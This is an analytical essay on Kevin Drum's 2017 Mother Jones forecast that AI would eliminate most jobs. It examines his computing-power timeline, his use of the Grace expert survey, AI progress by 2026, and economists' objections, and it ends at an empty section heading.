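# Kevin Drum's 2017 essay "You Will Lose Your Job to a Robot—and Sooner Than You Think": its forecasts, its argument and the record so far

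## What Drum predicted, and for when

"You Will Lose Your Job to a Robot—and Sooner Than You Think" is an essay by the American journalist Kevin Drum, published in the nonprofit magazine Mother Jones in the autumn of 2017. Drum predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would end most paid work between about 2025 and 2060. He expected computers to match people at every task by about the mid-2040s. Employers would then have no reason to hire people, since a machine could do any job, old or new, better and for less money. By "robot" he meant any machine or program that does human work, including the software in a self-driving truck. He expected a golden age within a century, but mass joblessness and poverty in the decades before it unless governments found a way to share what the robots produced.

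Drum's former editor Paul Glastris recalls in the Washington Monthly (2025) that Drum spent two years at Caltech, switched to journalism at California State University, Long Beach, graduated into the recession of 1981 and went to work for RadioShack. A job writing user manuals led to two decades in software marketing. He began blogging in 2001, and his site Calpundit won him a post at the Washington Monthly, where he wrote the "Political Animal" blog from 2004 to 2008. He then moved to Mother Jones and in 2021, when treatment for bone marrow cancer became too much for him, to his own site, Jabberwocking. He died on March 7, 2025, aged 66. Glastris remembers him as a moderate who wrote level-headed, non-alarmist commentary. The robot essay stands out against that description because it opened by telling readers that robots would take their jobs, whatever those jobs were.

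Drum had made the case before, in a 2013 essay for the same magazine called "Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?" He seems to have returned to it because of a Wired article in which James Surowiecki told readers not to worry. Drum answered that article in August 2017 in a blog post, Mother Jones' *Robots*, and disputed Surowiecki's view by name in the essay a couple of months later. Since 2013 there had also been the 2016 election, in which Drum thought working-class job losses had played a big role, and a survey in which a team from Oxford and Yale asked machine-learning researchers when computers would take over various human jobs. Most of his dates for particular occupations come from that survey.

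### Four types of work

Drum based his timetable on the way economists sort jobs, by whether the work is mainly physical or mainly cognitive and whether it is routine, meaning that it follows a predictable pattern. The examples are Drum's.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | digging ditches, driving trucks | short-order cook, home health aide |
| Cognitive | accounts-payable clerk, telephone sales | teacher, doctor, CEO |

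Drum expected routine work to be automated first, both in offices and outdoors, because robotics was advancing along with software. The order therefore depended only on how routine the work was. An invoice clerk would lose her job years before a home health aide, and a doctor would outlast a truck driver only because her cases vary more, and only by a decade or so.

The boundaries between Drum's categories are unclear. He counted ditch-digging as routine and construction work as nonroutine, and he listed retail sales jobs among those that machines could take over in the 2020s without saying which of his four categories they belong to. Since he put routine work at nearly half the US labor force, a small shift in the line between routine and nonroutine work would move millions of jobs from one decade to the next in his forecast.

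### The dated claims

Drum gave few of his forecasts a calendar year. He mostly wrote "within 20 years" or "in another 10 years or so", so the due dates below are counted forward from 2017. His claim about truck drivers is the vaguest. In October 2016 Otto, a subsidiary of Uber, had sent a truck 120 miles across Colorado with 2,000 cases of beer and nobody at the wheel. Drum expected the technology to reach full production "within a few years" and to put millions of drivers out of work. Five years is a fairly generous reading of "a few".

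| Falls due | What Drum forecast | How he dated it |
|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | Driverless trucks in full production; millions of truck drivers out of work | "within a few years" |
| About 2025 | First visible progress toward human-level AI | "around 2025" |
| About 2027 | A computer with the raw power of a human brain for less than $1 million | "in another 10 years" |
| About 2027 | Visible effects on employment | "in another 10 years or so" |
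| End of 2029 | Machines able to do all the work of transcribers, translators, commercial drivers and retail salespeople | the 2020s, from the survey |
| Mid-2030s | Routine work of all kinds gone | within a decade of the previous step |
| About 2037 | Perhaps half of people out of jobs | "within 20 years" |
| About 2045 | Human-level AI | two decades after 2025 |
| End of 2049 | Machines able to do nonroutine jobs such as surgeon, novelist, construction worker and police officer | the 2040s |
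| About 2057 | Most of the remaining workers out of jobs | "a couple of decades after that" |
| About 2060 | AI able to do any task people now do; nearly all normal jobs gone | "by 2060 or thereabouts" |

Some of the most striking numbers in the essay come from other people. Drum quoted the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the World Economic Forum, a group of AI experts writing in Scientific American, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former Microsoft and Google executive who had become an investor in Chinese AI companies. He plainly meant their figures to support his case, but he did not adopt them as his own forecasts, and some of them imply much faster change than his timetable.

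| Falls due | Forecast that Drum only quoted | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The rich world loses 5 million jobs to robots | World Economic Forum |
| About 2027 | AI "probably" replaces half of human jobs | Kai-Fu Lee |
| About 2027 | 40 percent of the 500 biggest companies vanish | AI experts in Scientific American |
| Early 2030s | 38 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation | PwC |

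Lee predicted that half of all jobs would be gone by 2027, whereas Drum predicted that "maybe" half would be gone by 2037. If Lee's forecast fails, that would be little evidence against Drum's.

These lists mix forecasts of what machines could do, such as a surgeon's work in the 2040s, with forecasts of job losses, such as the end of routine work by the mid-2030s. Drum moved quickly from the first kind to the second. The surveyed researchers had estimated when machines could take over certain jobs. Drum added that all routine jobs "could be gone" within a decade after that, and two paragraphs later in Mother Jones he described "the disappearance of routine work of all kinds" as something people would face if the survey was right. PwC's 38 percent refers to jobs at high risk of automation, which may not be lost, so it gives weaker support than Drum suggested when he wrote that PwC had said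 "much the same". He did report that the surveyed researchers thought it might take another century before literally everyone was jobless, but he called this "hardly any solace" because nearly all normal jobs would have gone long before.

Drum also expected AI to have little visible effect on jobs until the last few doublings of computing power. AI in his sense did not exist in 2017, he wrote, so it was not costing anyone a job, though he did say that mass unemployment "may be starting already". Apart from truck drivers, a healthy job market up to about 2027 is roughly what his account predicts, so it is at most weak evidence against him. He later postponed his date for truck drivers. In *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, a post he wrote for Jabberwocking some years later, he still expected AI to replace them, along with cashiers and groundskeepers, but thought this was "still a few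 years away from happening in volume".

Drum never said how many people would have to be out of work for it to count as mass unemployment. He came closest in a footnote to the August post in Mother Jones, though it describes only the final stage of job losses. He granted there that people might keep a few jobs, perhaps as legislators, CEOs or artists, but called this nitpicking, because even if 10 or 20 percent of jobs survived, the rest of the population would still be idle.

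### Human-level AI: 2040 or 2045?

People have reported several different dates for Drum's human-level AI, by which he meant AI able to do anything a normal human can do. Most of the confusion goes back to his 2013 essay, which opens with a scene from the future, quoted at length in *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology*: by 2040 computers the size of a softball are as smart as human beings, and no one needs to work anymore. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, accordingly gave his date as 2040 in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). Jim Birch's *When robots do the work* (2013), which passed the essay on to an Australian mailing list and quoted its closing proposals, took 2040 as roughly when robots would replace most workers. The radio program Marketplace told its listeners in *Why we could all be replaced by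 robots in the near future* (2013) that robots would be taking all of our jobs by 2025.

The 2025 date is almost certainly a misreading of Drum's illustration of how computing power grows. He asked readers to imagine filling an empty Lake Michigan, starting with one fluid ounce of water in 1940 and doubling the amount added every 18 months. After 70 years there are a few inches of water in places. Fifteen years later, in 2025, after about 57 doublings, the lake is full. In the same essay, Drum predicts that machines that can do everything will arrive in 2040.

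But 2040 is also wrong for the 2017 essay. There Drum described a curve of computing power on which progress toward AI becomes visible around 2025, machines reach about a tenth of the power of a human brain a decade later, and full human-level AI follows a decade after that, which gives 2045. In the August post, he guessed that the earliest signs of real AI were about a decade off and that full AI would come "20 or 30 years later". The wording suggests that the 20 or 30 years run from those early signs, which puts full AI between 2047 and 2057. If they run from 2017 instead, the range is 2037 to 2047.

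Drum gave two dates for human-level AI. The first was 2045, but later in the essay he wrote that by 2060 AI would be capable of performing any task that humans now do. He took the first date from his curve of computing power and the second from the survey, and did not reconcile them. The sentence about 2060 concerns what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, so the fifteen-year gap does not seem to be the time employers need to put the machines to work. The fairer date to hold him to is probably 2045, since it comes from his own argument, with 2060 as the date for the end of normal jobs.

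The 2017 essay put human-level AI five years later than Drum's 2013 essay had, and the workless world twenty years later. But Drum did not intend the 2013 dates as firm predictions. When he introduced that essay in a Mother Jones post, *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, he said that he had not proved his case ("Not by a mile") and meant it as a provocation. In the same post he made a more sober forecast, that a big chunk of the world would be permanently unemployed in two or three decades, which works out at 2033 to 2043. His 2017 forecast that perhaps half of people would be jobless by about 2037 falls within that range, so his view on mass unemployment had hardly changed.

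About two months before he died, Drum wrote in *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near* that he would "stick with 2033" for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. Human-level AI would therefore have to arrive by 2033 at the latest, at least twelve years before the 2045 date in his essay. He still expected permanent mass unemployment to follow. He had expected the same in an earlier Jabberwocking post, *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, where he saw no other plausible endpoint for true AI.

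### Remedies and politics

Drum thought nobody could stop the technology, because if America gave up AI research another country would get there first, so nearly all his remedies concern how money is distributed. The mildest in Mother Jones is a larger welfare state, with free health care and no time limit on unemployment insurance, which he saw as a way of refusing to accept that work was going away. Next comes a universal basic income, a state payment to everyone, either modest enough that people still want jobs or large enough to live on comfortably. He thought the larger payment was the likeliest outcome once the public accepted joblessness as permanent. A tax on robots, which Bill Gates had endorsed, might slow the job losses a little, but Drum thought it would push robot labor overseas unless every country had one. The government could instead own all intelligent robots, auction their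 services to private firms and divide the proceeds among everybody. It could tax all income at a flat 90 percent, or put high taxes on things that stay scarce when robots make everything else, such as beachfront property and original Rembrandts. Drum expected only the political left to act. He thought conservatives would treat each round of layoffs as a one-off event, as he said they did with droughts and hurricanes, because the cure was bad for the rich. He considered business too divided to help and unions too weak on their own. That left the Democratic Party and its allies, and he feared that if they had no answers ready, voters would rally around demagogues "far more effective and dangerous" than Donald Trump.

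## Computing power and the date of human-level AI

Drum based his date of 2045 on a comparison between computers and brains. He wrote in Mother Jones that the usual estimate of the human brain's power is 10 to 50 petaflops, a petaflop being a quadrillion (10^15) calculations per second. Computing power had doubled every couple of years for seventy years, and he expected it to keep growing for many more. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate stays tiny compared with a distant target for nearly all of its history. Computers need ten doublings, or about twenty years, to go from a thousandth of a brain's power to all of it, the same time they need to go from a billionth to a millionth, which hardly anyone notices. In a passage of his 2013 essay quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013), Drum compared a thousandth of a brain to a hamster, so twenty years of ordinary engineering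 progress would take machines from a hamster's level to a human's.

The argument also depends on the premise that a machine with the computing power of a brain will soon have a brain's abilities. Drum defended this premise only briefly, though he defended the doubling of computing power at length.

### Filling the lake

In Drum's 2013 example, someone adds one fluid ounce of water to an empty Lake Michigan in 1940, then adds twice the previous amount every 18 months. After n additions the lake holds 2^n − 1 ounces, so each addition is one ounce more than all the water already there. The real lake holds about 1,180 cubic miles, or 1.7 × 10^17 fluid ounces, and 2^57 is 1.4 × 10^17. The 57th addition, in 2024, therefore leaves it almost nine-tenths full, and the 58th, in mid-2025, overfills it.

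| Date | Additions | Water so far | Share of the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 7 | 1 gallon | next to nothing |
| 1970 | 21 | 16,000 gallons | one part in 80 billion |
| 2000 | 41 | about a millimeter deep | 0.001% |
| 2010 | 47 | about 3 inches deep | 0.08% |
| 2020 | 54 | 30 to 40 feet deep | over 10% |
| Mid-2025 | 58 | full | 100% |

These levels agree well with the ones Drum gave, which *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* reproduces. The lake's volume is a looser match for the brain's computing power. Wood (2013), in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, reported Drum's claim that 10 petaflops, converted to fluid ounces, would fill the lake. The lake holds about 17 times as many ounces, but at 18 months per doubling that is an error of only six years. Wood also reported that Drum expected the average computer to reach 10 petaflops by 2025, which was badly wrong. Microsoft's minimum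 for the laptops it has sold as "Copilot+" AI computers since 2024 is 40 trillion low-precision operations a second, 250 times slower than Drum expected.

### The arithmetic of the 2017 essay

In 2017 Drum predicted that computers would have a tenth of the human brain's power in about 2035 and all of it in about 2045. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If power doubles every two years, that is a little under seven years, so computers should match the brain by about 2042. Drum's ten-year gap implies a doubling time of three years, which is slower than any he stated. The 18-month doubling time in his lake example would give 2040, the date he gave in 2013. These differences matter little, since he was writing in round decades.

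The curve is harder to reconcile with the essay's claim that the fastest computer of 2017 already had about the power of a brain, since the curve reaches only a tenth of that power in 2035. The curve most likely describes a cheap machine, though Drum never said so. He put the price of brain-level power at more than $100 million in 2017 and under $1 million ten years later. Nine more doublings of computing power per dollar, one every two years from 2027 to 2045, would divide the price by 512 and bring it to about $2,000, roughly the price of a good home computer.

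An employer could have reason to buy a machine before it fell to that price. Drum pointed out that a robot can work 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time workers. A $1 million machine that lasts five years would cost about $48,000 a year for each worker it replaced, before electricity. If the software existed, hardware at the 2027 price could already compete with people in many jobs, so most of the wait until 2045 must be for software.

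Drum said nearly this himself a few months later. In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), he took 30 petaflops as the consensus figure for the brain and called software "almost certainly the gating item". He guessed that researchers would have affordable computers of that power in a decade or so, and true AI in two or three decades, between 2038 and 2048. AI Impacts, in *How AI timelines are estimated*, found that about half of the analyses it had collected also extrapolate hardware, usually to the point where the equivalent of a brain becomes cheap. The forecaster then adds a guess at how long the software will take, which in Drum's case accounts for more than half of the wait.

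### The price of a brain's worth of computing

Drum's price forecast is for 2027. For the price to fall from $100 million to $1 million in ten years, computing power per dollar must double every 18 months. If it doubled every two years, the price would still be about $3 million. Drum had some support for the faster rate. He noted in 2018 that the price of computing power had dropped about sevenfold in four years, a pace that would reduce it 130-fold in ten.

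Whether the forecast has come true depends on how many bits the machine uses for each number. Supercomputer rankings count calculations on 64-bit numbers. AI programs can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and chips can do far more calculations per second on those. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip in use in 2026, performs about 2.25 petaflops at 16 bits but only about 0.04 at 64 bits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that it would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

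At 16-bit precision, 14 chips supply Drum's 30 petaflops for about $500,000. Servers, networking and cooling might double that, so the forecast looks about right a year before its target date. The top of his range, 50 petaflops, would cost somewhat more than $1 million. At 64-bit precision, even 10 petaflops would take 250 chips and cost at least $7.5 million, so by that measure the forecast is wrong by a wide margin.

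The lower precision is fairer to use because AI software runs on it. At that precision, though, Drum's starting price was too high. In 2017 Nvidia was already selling a $149,000 computer, the DGX-1, that delivered nearly a petaflop at 16 bits. Ten or eleven of them would have matched the bottom of his range for about $1.6 million, not $100 million. The price of that much computing power at the same precision has fallen perhaps four- or fivefold in nine years, whereas doubling every two years would have cut it more than twentyfold. Chips that work at 8 or 4 bits make the drop larger, but still smaller than doubling every two years would have produced. AI companies now use vastly more computing power than in 2017, in large part because they spend vastly more money on it.

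Drum did foresee that much of the improvement would come from building specialized chips and linking more of them together, which is how AI hardware has developed since. He was responding to people who thought Moore's law (the regular doubling of chip performance) would run out. His example was Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which Google claimed was up to 30 times faster than an Intel processor at machine learning.

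### Whether power brings ability

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied to Drum in 2013 with *When Will AI Be Created?* According to the notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he argued that hardware trends were a poor guide because AI also needs software, which seemed to be the bottleneck and improves less smoothly. He also distrusted surveys of experts. He recommended against being confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. Counted from 2013, those limits fall in 2043 and 2113, so his advice counts against being sure of 2040 but doesn't rule it out.

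*Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when*, a shorter reply in Quartz, is evidently also by Muehlhauser. He observed that computers had matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors, found its own energy and worked with others on a home. He complained that Drum had spent at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law and one sentence on the difficulty of software. He did not conclude that AI was far off, because although software progress might stall, a breakthrough might also make some method 20 orders of magnitude more efficient.

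Drum answered that cheap hardware would produce the software. He wrote in 2017 that once computers able to compete with a brain cost under $1 million each, thousands of teams could test AI programs on them. In 2018 he wrote of tens of thousands of researchers, instead of only the one or two hundred with gigantic budgets. The blogger Bayesian Investor (December 2017) was about 60 percent confident that the availability of computing power mattered most to the speed of AI's takeoff. One reason was that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as hardware in several fields, which would make sense if better hardware was causing the better algorithms.

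Even if that is right, it does not give a date. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a later criticism of forecasts like Drum's, treats the arrival of AI as the product of three factors. A forecaster can extrapolate computing power from a graph but does not know the other two factors, and cannot predict the date without both. This seems correct, and the hardware of 2026 supports it. The largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips, which is the power of thousands of brains on Drum's scale, yet no one has built an AI that can do everything a person can.

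Drum also counted only the calculations needed to run an artificial brain and left out those needed to train it. If it needed as much experience as a 30-year-old person has, a computer as fast as a brain would take 30 years to train it, and training it in three months would take 120 such computers. A later method, "biological anchors", starts from the cost of training a model as big as a brain on the hardest tasks that people do. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* gives its result as more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. This method still relies on brain comparisons and hardware prices, but its wide range of dates reflects how much uncertainty they leave.

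Since 2017, more computing power has made AI much more capable, as Drum expected. But the leading systems came from a few companies with very large budgets rather than from thousands of teams with million-dollar machines.

### The survey behind his dates

Drum relied on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) for his forecasts about particular jobs. In May and June 2016, Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

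| What AI can do | Survey | Drum |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | 2024 | 2020s |
| Translate | 2024 | 2020s |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | 2020s |
| Sell in a shop | 2031 | 2020s |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | 2040s |
| Perform surgery | 2053 | 2040s |
| Do every task | 2061 | 2060 |
| Do every job | 2138 | "another century" |

Drum moved the forecasts for retail sales and surgery forward by a few years. His change to the translation forecast was more serious. The researchers estimated when a machine could translate about as well as a fluent speaker with no skill at translation, and Drum presented this as the date when translators' work would be fully automated. He also listed construction workers and police officers for the 2040s, but the survey did not ask about those jobs. The respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of being capable of any task by a certain year, but Drum left out the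 odds and wrote that it "will be capable" by then.

He was also misleading about the disagreement among the researchers. He wrote that Asian researchers were "even more optimistic" than North Americans about full AI within 40 years. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, but those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74, well beyond the 40 years Drum mentioned.

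The last two rows of the table differ by 77 years, although they seem to describe nearly the same event. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Since a job consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. Drum took the later date to be when the last people would lose their jobs, after AI could already do everything. But both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would do with them. The smaller group's answer therefore in effect contradicted his date of 2060, though he presented it as a footnote to that date.

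Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same gap when they repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023, and they do not know what causes it. The wording may be responsible, since only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after several about particular jobs, and thinking about a surgeon's work, for example, might have made respondents more cautious. Some may also have been thinking about adoption, although they were explicitly told to ignore it.

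The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier and 2045 in Drum's essay. For every occupation, the date was 2116. Both dates are uncertain. The forecast for tasks varied with how the question was asked, from 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability to 34 when they gave a probability for a given year.

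Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researchers had put in half the effort or algorithms had improved half as much. This only mildly supports Drum's emphasis on hardware, because the five answers were fairly close together.

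### AI in 2026

The Remote Labor Index is now better evidence than petaflops of how close AI is to human level. In this test, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, AI agents attempt real freelance projects that someone paid a professional to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". Drum expected the first visible progress at about this time, and a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is well beyond first visible progress. Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects, all of which a person could do at a computer.

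AI has progressed faster in mathematics than experts forecast. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved with the help of AI in November 2026.

Automation of physical work has gone more slowly. Driverless trucks, which Drum expected in full production within a few years, began carrying freight commercially between Dallas and Houston only in the spring of 2025. Within weeks Aurora, the company that runs them, put a human observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported in "Gemini Robotics 2.5" that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, but this was a proof of concept. The 2016 survey respondents had expected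 a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but the 2023 respondents still expected this to happen in the future.

By 2026 AI was proving famous theorems but had barely begun to drive trucks commercially. This differs from the order Drum predicted, since his scheme classes truck driving as routine work and research as non-routine.

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a poll from that spring on when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that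 this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts) in 2047.

Part of the gap exists because the panel answered before the autumn's results. The institute's question is also strict, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. Past accuracy is some reason to favor the earlier forecasts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute acknowledged that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a different group of forecasters got the benchmark scores for 2025 about right. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict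 2025 AI progress?* described them as roughly junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. One good year of benchmark forecasts is weak evidence for a date of 2030 and even weaker evidence for 2027.

Drum's date for human-level AI, 2045, was sixteen years earlier than the date in the survey he relied on. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives one researcher's median date for the full automation of remote work, also 2045, as an example of a long timeline.

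## Whether human-level AI would leave work for people

Drum thought that anyone who expected human-level AI had to expect mass unemployment as well. His reasoning, which he spread over the 2017 essay and several blog posts, comes to five steps:

1. Human-level AI can do any job that a person can do.
2. That includes any new job that AI creates.
3. The machine does the job better and more cheaply, and it can work 168 hours a week.
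4. Employers choose the cheaper worker.
5. So almost nobody has a job.

The claims about old and new jobs are true by definition, because AI that could not do some ordinary job would not be human-level. The claim about cost does not follow from that definition, although Drum wrote in *Please God, no more about the Luddites* that "by definition again" AI would do the new jobs "better and more cheaply than people". A reader objected in the comments that paying a janitor $35,000 a year is far cheaper than building a robot that can climb stairs and cope with rooms whose layout changes daily. Drum's real support for low cost is his forecast of hardware prices.

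The last step also needs more support than Drum gave it. An employer who can get an hour's work from a machine for $10 will not pay a person $20 for it, but might pay $9. So the premises imply only a ceiling on wages. Joblessness follows only if that ceiling is so low that people can't live on the pay, refuse it, or can't legally accept it.

### New jobs for old

The usual objection is that automation has always created as many jobs as it destroyed. James Surowiecki, whose Wired article provoked Drum in 2017, told Marketplace's *The robots aren’t coming for your job just yet* (2017) that automation tends to take over parts of jobs and leave the rest to people. Kai Ryssdal, the host, said, citing the article, that automation had eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census by 2010, the elevator operator. The economics blogger Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying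 jobs in the age of AI* that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, because people kept inventing new things for each other to do.

Drum answered that there has been only one Industrial Revolution, and one case isn't enough to predict the next. He also argued that it replaced mainly muscle, so people could move to work that needed brains, whereas AI will replace brains too.

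His count of one is too low. In Mother Jones he had listed steam engines, electricity and computers as separate waves of automation, and computers took over a good deal of brain work from clerks. But his point about brains is sound. Displaced workers found new jobs because they could still do things that machines could not, and human-level AI would by definition leave no such things. The economist Anton Korinek makes the same argument in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, saying that machines would learn the new jobs faster than people could, leaving workers "nothing to switch to".

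### Human company and shorter hours

Some customers may want a person however good the machine is. Drum told readers who were proud of their social skills that robots would match those too, but this doesn't answer the objection. A robot with equal social skills would not satisfy a patient who wants a human nurse, because it would still not be human.

Drum's better answer was that even if 20 percent of jobs survived, mass unemployment would follow. This assumes that the surviving share stays fixed. If machines make most goods very cheaply, people with money will have more to spend on whatever remains scarce, including human attention. Drum applied this reasoning to beachfront property and Rembrandts but not to labor. How many jobs this spending would support depends on how many people have money, and he expected most of the money to go to the owners of the robots.

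If only a fifth of the work were left for people, they could share it equally and each work an eight-hour week. Scott Winship made this point in *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment*, his Brookings reply to Drum's 2013 essay. If technology cut the demand for labor by a quarter, he wrote, everyone might work 25 percent less. He cited the economic historian Robert Fogel, who had predicted that Americans would gain more leisure between 1995 and 2040 than in the previous 115 years. Winship said he did not know whether Fogel would be right.

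Shorter hours are a good outcome only if people can afford them. A worker whose hours fall by a quarter needs hourly pay to rise by a third, or prices to fall by a quarter, to live as well as before. With an eight-hour week, hourly pay would have to rise fivefold or prices fall by 80 percent. Drum did expect goods to become cheap, so such a change is conceivable. Still, an employer might prefer one full-time worker to five part-timers who all need training, and Winship did not explain what would make employers divide the work among more people.

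### Surowiecki's test

Surowiecki also argued that mass automation would show up in the statistics. Companies install robots to get more output from each hour of work, so productivity should soar and jobs should become harder to find. In 2017 productivity was growing slowly and jobs were plentiful. Drum answered that AI could not appear in the figures because it did not exist yet. In the August 2017 Mother Jones post, he called Surowiecki's argument one of the "two absolute worst" against him.

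This works as a reply about AI, but Drum also wanted to use the statistics himself. He pointed to a falling share of people in work, flat middle-class wages and labor's declining share of national income since 2000, and said these trends were consistent with losses to "old-school automation". Surowiecki's test applies to old-school automation because it already existed, and slow productivity growth is evidence that it wasn't the main cause of these trends. Surowiecki told Marketplace that the country had lost about ten times as many jobs to trade, especially with China, as to automation.

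Drum and Surowiecki disagreed less about the future than their tone suggests. Surowiecki agreed that if automation took hold, growth would rise sharply and the problem would be how to distribute the gains.

### Comparative advantage

A less obvious objection from economists accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a less able producer can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. An executive who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

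Smith illustrates this with an AI that can produce $2,000 of value in an hour as an engineer or $1,000 as a doctor. A human doctor produces $200. Suppose the AI is simply faster, seeing five patients an hour to her one, and each appointment is worth $200. If only one hour of computing is available, the best arrangement is for the AI to do engineering while the doctor sees a patient, which yields $2,200. If the AI saw patients instead, the total would be $1,000 and she would have nothing useful to do. So she keeps her job, and it can pay up to $200 an hour.

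This result depends on computing being scarce. If companies can build more machines, they will keep building until the price of an hour of computing falls toward the cost of supplying it. Machines will then be available to treat patients, and the doctor will have to match the machines' price.

| Price of an hour of AI | AI's cost per patient | Most the doctor can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200, the full value of the appointment |
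| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 | $1 |

She has a comparative advantage in medicine in every row. In the last row it earns her a dollar an hour, which is below the US minimum wage and probably below what she needs to eat. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is something useful for her to do, but the pay may be too low to live on.

Smith accepts much of this. When he reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only said that plentiful, well-paid work was possible. Such work requires a limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power or legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centers use. He thinks a shortage of computing power is plausible because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy worries him more, since people need it too. Horses were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles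 arrived, but the land and human effort they required had become more valuable for other uses. The owners of AI might likewise bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food, though Smith expects governments to prevent that.

Drum's prices imply a very low ceiling on wages. Over five years of round-the-clock work, his $1 million machine costs about $23 an hour, and the $2,000 machine of 2045 costs about 5 cents an hour plus electricity. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a model with a similar result, in which labor and capital become perfect substitutes and wages collapse to the return on capital while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. Low wages would buy more in such a world because machines would make many goods cheap, though not land.

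Drum gave Smith a different answer. *Will AI take all the jobs?* (Angry Bear, 2024) quotes him doubting that people would all keep working just because the last 0.01 percent of computing power had a better use. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that voters would accept lives of drudgery for a slightly larger economy. He may be right about the politics, but he gives up the claim that employers would have no use for people. People who could have jobs but vote to live without them are not unemployed in the usual sense. Korinek answers the same objection better by arguing that people might keep a comparative advantage in a few niches but still earn too little to live on.

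### Job losses before human-level AI

Even if Drum's argument is correct, it applies only once machines can do everything, which he expected in about 2045. Several of his most alarming forecasts are for earlier dates, such as half of people being out of jobs by about 2037. Until 2045, by his own timetable, there would still be work that machines could not do. A truck driver who lost his job in 2030, for example, could become a home health aide. Drum gave no reason why there would be too few such jobs.

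The effect of partial automation on jobs depends largely on demand. If AI takes over half the work in an occupation, each worker can produce twice as much. Employment then stays the same if lower prices lead customers to buy twice as much. If they buy only 50 percent more, a quarter of the workers lose their jobs, and if they buy three times as much, employers need 50 percent more workers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, note that standard economic models give no definite answer for the short run and show no effect on employment in the long run, partly because automating some tasks makes others more valuable.

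Mass unemployment could still come early if AI improved faster than people could retrain. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer that AI might end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". Drum hinted at something similar in *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, where he expected AI to make millions of people unemployable. The cashiers, truck drivers and groundskeepers he named number about 6 million, a few percent of the US workforce. Surowiecki's test is a reasonable place to start looking for evidence of whether they would find other work, and how soon.

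### Whether economists were complacent

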